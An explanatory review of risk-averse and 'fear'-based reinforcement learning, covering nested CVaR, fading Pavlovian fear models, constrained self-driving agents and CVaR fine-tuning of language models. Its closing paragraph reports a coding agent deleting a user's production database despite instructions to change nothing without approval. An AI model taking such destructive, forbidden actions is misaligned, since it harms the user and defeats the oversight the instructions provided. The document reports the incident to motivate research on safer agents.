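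Pessimism compounds when an agent applies it at every step. Suppose each step carries a 5 percent chance of death, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it survives to the end. If it considers only the worst 10 percent of outcomes at each step, death makes up half of those outcomes, so the agent plans as if the chance of death were 50 percent. In general, an agent that considers only the worst share α of outcomes treats a chance of death h as h/α, provided α is larger than h. Ten steps from the reward, the true chance of survival is about 60 percent, but the agent plans as if it were 0.1 percent.

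Favourable gambles can look terrible for the same reason. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each stage pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Ten stages are worth 8 on average, but nested CVaR at 10 percent counts every stage as −1, for a total of −10. They suggest that some extreme risk aversion in people could come from judging a long plan one step at a time. If so, considering the plan as a whole should reduce the aversion, which they offer as a prediction to test.

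A risk-averse agent could know exactly how dangerous a place is and still avoid it. If it wrongly believes that a place is dangerous, risk aversion also keeps it from correcting the mistake, because it never goes there to learn that it is safe.

Suppose Route B is perfectly safe and yields a reward of 20 every time, but the agent starts out believing that one trip in a hundred ends in a loss of 500. A risk-neutral agent values the route at 14.8, takes it, and gradually learns that the disasters don't happen. An agent that uses 5 percent CVaR values it at −84 and takes Route A. If its initial belief carries the weight of a hundred past trips with one disaster, about 940 safe trips would change its mind, but it never takes Route B, so its belief stays the same. An agent that wrongly thinks a road is safe does correct its mistake, but only after it keeps driving there and crashes.

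A similar loop can start from an agent's doubts about its own future choices. Where ordinary Q-learning counts only the best next action, Mahajan and Seymour describe a pessimistic version that mixes the best and the worst:

V(s) = (1 − β) × best Q-value + β × worst Q-value

If the best action is worth 10 and the worst −100, a β of 0.1 lowers the value of the state to −1. The lower value then spreads back to earlier states, so the agent starts to avoid places far from the danger.

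*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models how mice approach an unfamiliar object. The model accounts for the range from brave to timid animals by varying both the share of bad outcomes a mouse considers and its prior beliefs about the hazard. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics of its decision process* reports an experiment in which people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. Their avoidance weakened over the 324 trials but was still strong at the end, although nothing unpleasant happened in any of them.

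### Fear that fades as the world becomes predictable

An agent with less fear would explore more, but it would also have more accidents while learning. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, propose making fear strong at first and letting it fade. Their agent has two learners. The instrumental one is ordinary Q-learning, which counts rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian one, named after Pavlov's experiments on learned reflexes, learns only from punishments:

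F(s) ← F(s) + α [ p + γF(s′) − F(s) ]

Here p is the size of the punishment, or zero if there was none, and F(s) is the total future punishment the agent expects from state s. The two learners combine in a score for each action:

score = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω F(s) for withdrawal actions
score = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) for all other actions

The agent usually takes the action with the highest score. The weight ω is the influence of fear, and it depends on recent prediction errors. If δ is the latest error in the agent's Q-value, meaning the bracket in the Q-learning formula, then

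Ω ← (1 − k) Ω + k |δ|
ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Ω is a running average of error size, k controls how fast it changes, and κ converts it into ω, a weight between 0 and 1. With k at 0.1 and κ at 2, five consecutive errors of size 1 raise ω from 0 to 0.82. After 20 steps without errors, ω falls to 0.10.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a loss of 0.1 on painful squares. One move in ten slipped sideways by accident. They compared fixed values of ω with the fading version over 1,000 episodes, averaging ten runs. Raising the fixed weight to 0.5 reduced the total pain but added many steps. At 0.9 the agent wandered instead of heading for the goal, and did badly on both pain and steps. The fading version had almost as little pain as the fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

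In a separate maze, the larger reward lay beyond a painful patch. Agents with a higher fixed level of fear chose the smaller reward more often and learned less about the value of the route to the larger one. Mahajan and colleagues see this as an advantage because a separate memory of punishment can limit losses that an agent would otherwise accept for a large reward. But avoidance also kept these agents from getting experience they needed.

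Mahajan and colleagues tuned the fading agent's k and κ for each environment, using the same measures of pain and steps by which they judged the result, so they claim only that suitable settings exist. The agent also began with knowledge that an ordinary Q-learner lacks, because its withdrawal actions came from earlier training in the same grid with punishments alone, as a stand-in for evolution. The researchers also accept that a single learner with a greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

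A virtual-reality experiment with 28 healthy adults tested for fading fear in people. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish in one of four colours appeared, and the participant either touched it or pulled back. A wrong choice usually led to an electric shock, set at 80 percent of the highest level the person was willing to tolerate. For one colour, touching prevented the shock 80 percent of the time, and for another, pulling back did. With the other two colours, a shock came half the time whatever the person did, but in the second half of the experiment these shocks became controllable too.

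Participants received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have led to about 120, and perfect ones to about 66. Mahajan and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the tendency to pull back when they tested for it directly. They then fitted four models to the choices: plain learning, learning with a constant preference for touching or withdrawing, and two versions that added either fixed or fading fear to that preference. The fading model predicted held-out data best, and it also came first when they included reaction times. But most of the improvement over plain learning came from the constant preference, and the switch from fixed to fading fear gave the next largest gain.

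That is modest support for the theory. The task only became more predictable, so the model's fit could reflect something else that changed during the session, such as people getting used to the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable over time. If the theory is right, some anxiety disorders may come from a failure to reduce fear once a situation becomes predictable, and treatment could focus on helping people tell controllable threats from uncontrollable ones.

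### When a familiar place hides a rare disaster

Prediction errors measure surprise, and an agent can spend a long time in a dangerous place without being surprised. On Route B, a long run of good trips moves the agent's estimate towards 20, the errors shrink towards zero, and fear loses its influence, but the chance of disaster on the next trip is still 1 in 100. When a disaster comes, fear jumps to its highest level, although the trips that follow are no more dangerous than the ones before.

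With k at 0.1, a shock's effect on Ω halves after seven uneventful trips, but disasters on Route B are a hundred trips apart on average. With k at 0.001, the effect would take nearly 700 trips to halve, long enough to last from one disaster to the next, but the agent would also stay afraid of harmless roads for hundreds of trips.

The separate memory of punishment doesn't solve the problem either, because it fades with uneventful trips, even though a large reward cannot erase it. With a learning rate of 0.1, one loss of 500 raises the fear value of Route B from 0 to 50, and 20 uneventful trips lower it to about 6.

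Fear that is designed to fade can also stay too strong. In the grid experiment, ω settled at 0.42 rather than near zero because accidental sideways moves kept producing errors. Mahajan and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish between different kinds of uncertainty. An agent's fear can therefore stay high in a place that is unpredictable but harmless, and fade in one that is predictable but deadly.

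A better rule would reduce the agent's fear as evidence of safety accumulates, which takes much longer than gaining familiarity. After 100 trips without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that risk, Route B would average only 4.4, less than Route A. An agent that compares routes by their average outcome would need about 155 trips without a disaster to rule out a risk high enough to make Route A better, and an agent using 5 percent CVaR would need about 3,100. Löhr and colleagues' agent followed a similar principle by planning for the highest crash probability consistent with its records. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, however, and an agent would learn very little about ice on the bridge in January from 3,100 summer trips.

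## Fear as a limit in self-driving agents

A designer who adds a fear penalty has to decide how much each unit of fear lowers the agent's reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within the limit. Three self-driving systems published between 2023 and 2026 apply this method to a computed fear signal.

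### A limit in place of a fixed penalty

A constrained problem keeps harm separate from reward. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes and d is the limit. The usual solution introduces a multiplier λ, which acts as the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates:

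1. The agent improves its policy for the combined score, return − λ × cost.
2. λ rises if the average cost is above d. If the cost is below d, λ falls, but never below zero.

Suppose a designer limits disasters to 0.5 percent of trips on the two routes from earlier, where Route A always pays 10 and Route B averages 14.8 with a disaster on one trip in 100. With λ at 0, the agent always takes B, which breaks the limit. If λ then rises by 50 per round of training, it reaches 500 after ten rounds. This lowers Route B's average to 9.8, so the agent switches to A. Because A has no disasters, λ drops to 450 and the agent returns to B. From then on, the agent takes B in half of the rounds, and λ moves between 450 and 500, above and below the value of 480 at which the routes are equally good.

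A fixed penalty gives the same policy as a limit if it equals the value at which λ settles and only one policy is best at that value. The second condition does not hold for the choice between routes A and B. At a penalty of exactly 480, every mixture of A and B is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose B half the time. With a slightly lower penalty it always takes B, and with a slightly higher one it always takes A. If the policy that is best without the limit already satisfies it, λ falls to zero and the agent behaves as if there were no limit.

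The two methods also respond differently when rewards change. If the reward for a good trip on Route B were 40 instead of 20, the route would average 34.6 with a fixed penalty of 500, and the agent would take it every time. Under the limit, λ would rise to about 2,460 and the agent would still take Route B on only half of its trips.

Crashes are a poor training signal once they become rare. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that constrained methods often fail to eliminate violations because the cost signal becomes sparse as the agent improves. A fear signal based on predictions is available at every step, even when nothing goes wrong.

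### FNI-RL and its adversary

In *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) modelled their system, FNI-RL, on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in defensive responses to threats. NTU, the Singapore university where the team worked, describes FNI-RL's fear signal as a combination of anticipated harm and uncertainty (NTU, 2024).

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, explain that FNI-RL trains two agents together. The protagonist maximises its return while keeping its cumulative fear below a bound. The adversary tries to make the same fear as large as possible. The system combines both agents' action probabilities to choose each action, so the protagonist has to learn to stay within its bound despite constant interference. In training, the fear counts against the value of an action:

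score = Q(s, a) − fear(s, a)

An agent that can cope with an adversary should have some safety margin in ordinary traffic. The adversary also keeps producing dangerous situations after the agent has learned to avoid them, which may make the agent less likely to forget how. However, the adversary can make the agent drive too cautiously by preparing it for combinations of bad luck that hardly ever happen.

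The project's code page, TMIS-Turbo's *FNI-RL*, lists four junction tasks and one longer route, all in the traffic simulator SUMO. The code builds partly on SMBPO, the method Thomas and colleagues used to simulate the near future. For FNI-RL, He and colleagues report fewer safety violations than for their baseline agents, and performance comparable to that of 30 certified human drivers. According to NTU, the agent was better than the human drivers at avoiding a collision when a vehicle suddenly cut into its lane. Both later systems used FNI-RL as a baseline, so there are two more sets of crash figures for it.

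### A fear signal that calls an expert

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call their system SAGE "self-aware" because it estimates when its own driving is unreliable. Several neural networks predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation, such as a crash. The fear signal is

F = β × violation probability + (1 − β) × uncertainty

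where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a familiar road with a violation probability of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.175. A strange road with a probability of only 0.1 but an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.3. SAGE can also simulate several steps ahead and calculate fear from the predicted situation.

The uncertainty term should measure what the networks do not know, but its formula averages each network's predicted spread and leaves out disagreement between the networks. If one network places another car at 0 metres and a second places it at 10, each with a spread of 0.1, the average is still 0.1. The 2025 system by Hu and colleagues adds the variance between the networks' predictions, which would reveal the disagreement.

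SAGE keeps average fear below a limit, F₀, and raises λ when the average exceeds it. Its learning target is

target = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′, a′) ]

This resembles the target in intrinsic fear, except that λ changes during training. After a violation, the target is instead a large loss, −c*.

Fear is also used during training to trigger a handover. When it passes a threshold, an expert briefly takes control, and the agent later learns to imitate the expert's actions. The expert is a person, a set of rules or another trained policy, depending on the experiment. The threshold drops when the networks' recent predictions have been wrong, so the expert steps in earlier in unfamiliar surroundings. Imitation is given more weight when the agent estimates a higher Q-value for the expert's action than for the one it would have chosen.

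To set c*, Hu and colleagues add fear to the calculation by Thomas and colleagues, in which a violation follows within H steps once it is unavoidable. The loss has to make the best unsafe path worth less than the worst safe one, which earns the lowest reward for ever, with maximum fear:

c* = (r_max − r_min) / (γ^H (1 − γ)) + λ / γ^H − r_max / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99, H at 10 and λ at 1, c* is about 11.7. The term λ / γ^H, which accounts for fear, is too small because the derivation subtracts fear once from each path, whereas the learning target subtracts it at every step. A safe path with maximum fear throughout would score about −99 and an unsafe path with no predicted fear about −1, so the agent would score higher by crashing. Preventing this would require a c* of about 120. The case is extreme, but a guarantee has to cover crashes that the networks fail to predict.

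### SAGE's results

The main crash figures come from simulations based on traffic recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. SAGE trained on 400 scenarios, and the test used 100 others. In the normal scenarios, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, while in the adversarial ones they take paths that make near-collisions more likely. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms with no safety limit.

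| Test result | SAC | TD3 | FNI-RL | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, normal | 21.2% | 20.6% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision rate, adversarial | 43.8% | 46.6% | 29.0% | 13.2% |
| Success rate, adversarial | 46.8% | 44.0% | 63.8% | 79.6% |
| Average speed, adversarial (m/s) | 8.38 | 8.52 | 8.07 | 7.94 |

SAGE drove only about 5 percent slower than SAC, so slower driving is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. But the reward subtracts just 1 for a collision, as much as it adds for one unit of forward progress. SAC and TD3 therefore had little direct incentive to avoid crashes, while SAGE also trained with the loss c*. A version of SAC with a larger crash penalty would have been a fairer baseline.

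SAGE also had an expert to learn from, which makes the effect of fear hard to isolate. In another experiment, the agents drove one long route for 1,000 episodes and then a different one for 500. SAGE lost less performance at the switch than ordinary reinforcement learning or FNI-RL, but its expert for the second route was a policy that had already trained there. In a test in the CARLA simulator, where a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked truck, SAGE's expert had learned from human drivers, while the ordinary agent had no such help.

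The physical tests used a small wheeled robot indoors, with 20 trials in each of four obstacle layouts. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials and SAC in 47. HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections without a fear signal, succeeded in 70, so expert help could account for much of SAGE's lead over SAC. SAGE's 80 successes are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 percent. In the layout where another vehicle repeatedly crossed the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but after further training the robot learned to steer behind the vehicle, which the expert had not shown it.

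None of the results for the three systems comes from driving on a public road. The Waymo recordings show real traffic, but the agents drove in a simulator.

### Brain-SAD and fear of an action

Rong and colleagues object that FNI-RL ties fear to the state and not to the action the car is about to take. If a car is 20 metres behind another and fear depends only on that distance, fear is the same for braking and accelerating, so subtracting it from both scores does not change which one is higher. This is less of a problem if the learning target includes fear at the next state, because accelerating then loses value by leading to a state with more fear. It is unclear how far the objection applies to FNI-RL, because its fear includes anticipated harm, according to NTU.

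Brain-SAD, a system from September 2026, calculates fear separately for each candidate action. Several networks simulate what would follow, and the system combines their averages:

F(s, a) = β × collision probability + (1 − β) × uncertainty

Rong and colleagues use the same components as SAGE. The result feeds two running signals, one for nervousness and one for calmness, which they name after the brain chemicals norepinephrine and serotonin. The balance between these signals determines which of two driving policies the agent uses.

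When calmness is higher, a long-term policy handles ordinary traffic. It estimates each action's future reward Q and its fear cost Ψ, a weighted mix of fear and the ordinary long-term safety cost. It then shifts probability towards actions with a better balance:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((Q − λΨ) / η)

Here η controls how sharply the probabilities change. Suppose merging has a Q of 10 and a fear cost of 0.6, while waiting has a Q of 9 and a fear cost of 0.1. If both actions start with a probability of 50 percent, with λ at 4 and η at 1, the probability of waiting rises to about 73 percent.

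When nervousness is higher, a short-term policy takes over and must brake at least as hard as the most urgent nearby vehicle requires. The required deceleration is v² / (2(D − D_min)), where v is the closing speed, D the distance and D_min the minimum gap. A car closing at 8 metres per second from 18 metres away, with a minimum gap of 2 metres, must brake at 2 metres per second squared. Rong and colleagues call this limit a "fear boundary", although it comes from the physics of stopping rather than from learned fear.

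All the tests ran in the traffic simulator SUMO, at junctions without traffic lights. In Scene B, another vehicle suddenly turns into the car's path, and in Scene C, two vehicles do so in heavier traffic.

| Test | Crash-free, FNI-RL | Crash-free, Brain-SAD | Time, FNI-RL | Time, Brain-SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene B | 96.7% | 97.6% | 24.9 s | 22.3 s |
| Scene C | 93.5% | 97.1% | 30.9 s | 28.1 s |
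| Six junctions in a row | 92.2% | 94.0% | 120.9 s | 99.9 s |

The figures are averages over three rounds of 150 episodes each, recorded while the agents were still training. In Scene B, the difference is about four crashes in 450 episodes. The difference is larger in Scene C, but Brain-SAD's median time to collision there (the time before it would hit a neighbouring vehicle at their current speeds) was only 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.57 for Iso-Dream++, another learned driving system. Rong and colleagues describe Brain-SAD's speeding as somewhat aggressive.

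### Does the fear term help?

The way to test this is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Hu and colleagues do not report one for SAGE's fear term. Rong and colleagues report several for Brain-SAD, in Scene B and in Scene A, a simpler left turn:

| Version of Brain-SAD | Crash-free, Scene A | Crash-free, Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.7% | 97.6% |
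| No simulated futures | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Long-term policy only | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Long-term policy only, no fear cost | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Short-term policy only | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Short-term policy only, no fear boundary | 86.7% | 82.0% |

Removing the fear cost from the long-term policy raised its crash rate in Scene B from 2.7 to 6.4 percent without making trips any faster. But the fear cost includes the ordinary safety cost, so this test removed both. The result supports having a safety limit, but it does not show whether a fear-based limit works better than an ordinary one.

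The fear boundary had the largest effect, although it contains no learned fear. When Rong and colleagues removed only its braking rule, the short-term policy still avoided crashes in 93.1 percent of Scene A episodes and 92.0 percent of Scene B episodes. The share of crash-free episodes fell much more when they also removed the fixed limits on steering and acceleration.

Two other ablations come closer to testing fear. One leaves out the collision probability when the system simulates the future, and the other leaves out the uncertainty. Success fell by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The paper's text and table differ on which version lacked which part, so these results do not show how much the uncertainty term contributes.

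Neither SAGE nor Brain-SAD was compared with the most informative baseline, an otherwise identical agent with a multiplier and an ordinary crash cost. Rong and colleagues compared Brain-SAD with nine driving methods that they class as constrained, but these methods differ from Brain-SAD in too many ways to isolate the effect of fear. One of them, Iso-Dream++, was crash-free in 97.3 percent of Scene B episodes, almost the same rate as Brain-SAD, although it took about a third longer.

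The word "fear" is not essential. The 2025 system by Hu and colleagues, which has the same first author as SAGE, uses the same formula to combine predicted cost and uncertainty and limits the average in the same way, but calls the result "potential risk". Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, study agents with a model that predicts future violations, also without calling it fear. Predicting harm before it happens is a plausible improvement on counting crashes. To find out how much it helps, researchers could train the same agent with each of three costs (actual crashes, predicted crash probability, and the full fear signal), using the same expert each time.

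### What a limit on average fear permits

Average fear can stay within the limit even when fear is very high during a single drive. Suppose F₀ is 0.1. In a one-minute drive, fear could be at its maximum of 1 for six seconds and zero for the rest. It could also stay at 1 for one entire drive in ten, as long as it was zero in the other nine. SAGE updates λ from experience in its replay buffer, so calm driving from earlier episodes can offset a dangerous episode now.

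A limit on fear is also a poor guide to the number of crashes. With β at 0.5 and no uncertainty, an F₀ of 0.1 permits a violation probability of 20 percent at every step. To keep the risk of a crash below 1 percent over 600 steps, that probability would have to be about one in 60,000 per step. If the designer lowered F₀ to match, an uncertainty of 0.01 would push fear to roughly 600 times the limit, and the car could hardly drive anywhere.

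A limit can instead apply at every step. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses a safety filter, which checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. If the chance of leaving a set of safe states is at most δ at each step, the chance of staying inside for K steps is at least (1 − δ)^K. Low risk at some steps can no longer offset high risk at others, but small risks still accumulate. With δ at 0.001, the guaranteed chance of staying inside for 600 steps is only about 55 percent.

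SAGE's handover to an expert and Brain-SAD's braking rule also work step by step, but neither has a bound of this kind. The handover protects the car only while an expert is available, and Hu and colleagues evaluated the trained agent without an expert in the route-switching experiment.

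## Training on the worst outcomes instead of the average

When a limit applies to average fear, calm drives can offset dangerous ones. Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of episodes, prevents this because good episodes do not count towards the objective. Researchers developed the method on simulated mazes and cars and later applied it to language models.

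### A formula for the worst share

An agent that trains on CVaR has to know which returns belong to the worst share, and the boundary moves whenever its policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that finds the boundary and the CVaR together. For a worst share α of the return G,

CVaR = max over η of [ η − (1/α) × E[(η − G)₊] ]

Here η is a trial value for the boundary, and (η − G)₊ is the shortfall, which is how far the return G falls below η, or zero if it does not.

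Route B yields 20 on 99 trips in 100 and −500 on the other. With a worst share of 5 percent and η at 20, the formula gives 20 − 20 × (0.01 × 520) = −84, the same CVaR as before. The result falls to −92 with η at 10 and to −274 with η at 30. Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term but increases the amount subtracted by 1/α times the share of outcomes below η, so the best η is where that share reaches α. For any fixed η, the bracket contains only an ordinary average, which an agent can estimate from samples and improve by changing η and its policy together.

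### One batch by hand

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, without using Q-values to rank actions. The agent runs a batch of episodes, gives each one a weight, and makes the actions in it more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. A risk-neutral agent can use the return minus the batch average as the weight. For CVaR, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version:

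gradient ≈ 1/(αN) × Σ (R − q) × ∇ log(probability of the episode's actions)

N is the number of episodes, R is an episode's return, and q is the cutoff return for the worst share of the batch. The sum includes only episodes with a return of q or less.

Suppose an agent makes ten trips, half on a slow road and half on a fast one, and trains on the worst 20 percent. The two lowest returns are −10 and 10, so q is 10.

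| Trips | Return | Weight, average | Weight, worst 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on the slow road | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 on the fast road | 20 | +8 | 0 |
| 1 on the fast road, with an accident | −10 | −22 | −20 |

A single number, x, sets the log-odds of choosing the fast road, and the odds start even. Each fast trip contributes half its weight to the gradient, and each slow trip contributes minus half its weight. Training on the average gives a gradient of (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) / 10 = +1, which makes the fast road more likely. Training on the worst 20 percent gives 0.5 × (−20) / 2 = −5, which makes the fast road less likely.

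### Wasted data and blindness to success

Nine of the ten trips had no effect on the second update. When training uses only the worst 5 percent of episodes, a batch of 400 leaves at most about 20 to learn from, and estimates from so few are noisy. Greenberg and colleagues put the loss of efficiency at a factor of 1/α, where α is the share of episodes used.

A worse problem is that the agent may never learn from its successes. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path passes a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and has the best 5 percent CVaR.

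The standard method never learned the long path, although the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in some batches. Those episodes went well, so none of them fell in the worst 5 percent. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in all of the worst episodes, for a return of −32. When every return in the worst 5 percent is the same, R − q is zero for all of them and the policy stops changing.

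Larger batches make this worse. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α at 5 percent, β at 25 percent and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping in a million steps is below one in ten million.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. It trains on all episodes at first and gradually narrows to the worst 5 percent over the first 80 percent of training, so the agent can learn from some successes. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as a maze with a guard who imposes a large penalty, and weights the episodes to correct for the extra sampling. Both parts were necessary in the maze. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short path, and with only the extra sampling, it still failed to learn from successful episodes.

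In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in 0.2 percent of its decisions. CeSoR cut the average penalty in the worst 1 percent of drives by 28 percent compared with the baselines. Standard CVaR training, which considers only the worst episodes, did worse than risk-neutral training even on this measure. In a third task, renting servers to handle user requests, standard CVaR training wastefully kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more at peak load.

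CeSoR needs a simulator or another way to control the training conditions. Markowitz and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps every episode and gives moderately more weight to the poor ones. In Safety Gym, this reduced the penalties for adverse events and raised total reward.

### When the best plan changes part-way

CVaR applies to the total return of an episode, which makes it hard to optimize with methods that plan one step at a time. Suppose a delivery has two legs. On the first, there is a 50% chance of a traffic jam that reduces the return by 100. On the second, the agent chooses between a safe road that adds 10 and a gamble that adds 40 or subtracts 10 with equal probability. The agent tries to maximize its average return over the worst half of outcomes.

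At the start of the trip, CVaR averages the results over the worst half of days, which are the days with a jam. The agent should therefore choose the second leg after a jam by its average, which is 15 for the gamble and 10 for the safe road. The CVaR of the whole trip is −85 if the agent gambles after a jam and −90 if it takes the safe road. But an agent that recalculates CVaR for the second leg alone after a jam values the gamble at −10 and the safe road at 10, so it takes the safe road and abandons the plan that was best at the start.

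This is known as time inconsistency. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds that the best policy may depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that applying CVaR again at every step makes the plan consistent and dependent only on the current state. But this is the nested CVaR that Gagne and Dayan studied, in which pessimism compounds over long plans.

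Another solution is to treat the reward collected so far as part of the state. Once η is fixed, the shortfall depends only on the final total, so ordinary planning works again. But even a small problem then has a continuous quantity to track. Many researchers therefore adopted a method that takes less computation, which tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can choose the wrong policy however finely it divides the risk levels.

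A one-step example shows the error. An agent lands in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a coin flip between −50 and 100. In the second, it receives 10. Over the worst 50 percent of outcomes, the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and the coin flip gives −20, so no policy can do better than 0. The risk-level method, however, calculates a value of 2.5. Its calculation includes an adversary that decides how much of the worst 50 percent comes from each state, and it lets the agent choose an action after that decision, whereas a real agent has to commit to a policy first.

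Hau and colleagues show that the calculation is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only when used to find the best one. Their result contradicts published claims that several algorithms are optimal, and it affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

### CVaR for language models

A language model chooses each word based on all the earlier text, and the methods below train on scores for complete answers or tasks. They therefore do not rely on the faulty calculation, but they still have to deal with wasted data and blindness to success.

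Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. RLHF usually also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its original version. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes this procedure to train on the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. The method narrows training to these answers gradually, a technique borrowed from Greenberg and colleagues, and starts from a model already trained on positive examples.

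One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score rose from −2.61 to −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and to −0.44 with the risk-averse version. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts normal text, rose slightly from 44.3 to 47.4. The risk-averse version also gave the least toxic continuations in two other tasks.

Each batch mixed different prompts, so the lowest scores probably came mostly from the hardest ones. If so, the training resembles extra practice on difficult material, which is useful but differs from training a model to avoid a rare bad answer to an ordinary question.

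### One model with adjustable caution

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to each prompt separately, so the tail consists of the worst answers to the same prompt. It also makes α an input to the model. A medical service could set α low to focus on the worst answers, and a creative-writing tool could use the same model with α set high.

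Each training step works as follows:

1. The system draws a batch of prompts and a risk level α for each one.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt at that risk level, and the reward model scores them, with the usual penalty for drift.
3. A small threshold network predicts η, the boundary of the worst share, from the prompt and α.
4. The system updates the threshold network and the language model using the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula.

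Gradient updates move the threshold η toward the value that has a share α of the answers below it. The gradient is 1 − p/α, where p is the share of answers below η. If α is 0.2 and one answer in ten is below η, the gradient is +0.5 and η rises. If four in ten are below η, the gradient is −1 and η falls.

Liu and colleagues compared supplying α as text in the prompt, through the model's final layer, and through its attention layers, which combine information from different words. Text worked worst. They chose the attention version, in which a small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments. It adds about 1 percent to the parameter count and 8 percent to the training time.

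The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, with further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three benchmarks were positive film reviews, non-toxic continuations, and Safe-RLHF, which covers 19 categories of harm. The model trained at risk levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent and was then tested at levels in between. Each score in the table is the CVaR at the level shown, and higher is better.

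| Pythia-70M version | Safe-RLHF, 20% | Safe-RLHF, 80% | Reviews, 20% | Reviews, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

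One risk-conditioned model nearly matched fixed models trained separately for each test level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. It also beat a system that blended the outputs of two neighbouring fixed models. The blended system scored 7.20 on Safe-RLHF at 20 percent.

It is less clear that the risk level needs to be adjustable. On Safe-RLHF, the model fixed at 10 percent came within 0.06 points of the risk-conditioned model at every test level, less than the variation between training runs. It also beat the model fixed at 90 percent on the broad 80 percent measure, so extra caution did not visibly reduce performance there. The reviews suggest a trade-off, with the 10 percent model scoring 0.79 on the broad measure and the 90 percent model scoring 0.89, but that gap is much smaller than the standard deviation across five runs, which was about 0.25 for both models.

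These benchmarks measure sentiment, toxicity and harm but not helpfulness, so an evasive answer can score well on harm. Liu and colleagues also used Gemma 4, a different language model, as a judge. On Safe-RLHF, it preferred the separate models to the risk-conditioned model in 52 to 56 percent of comparisons, and preferred the risk-conditioned model to the other alternatives. This makes it less likely that the gains came from quirks of one reward model, although the judge also scored only safety.

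### Tool-using agents and hidden hazards

Language-model agents that delete files or send payments can do harm while carrying out a harmless request. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a user's production database despite instructions to change nothing without approval. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for situations in which acting at once usually works but is disastrous in a small share of cases, while checking first always has a small downside.

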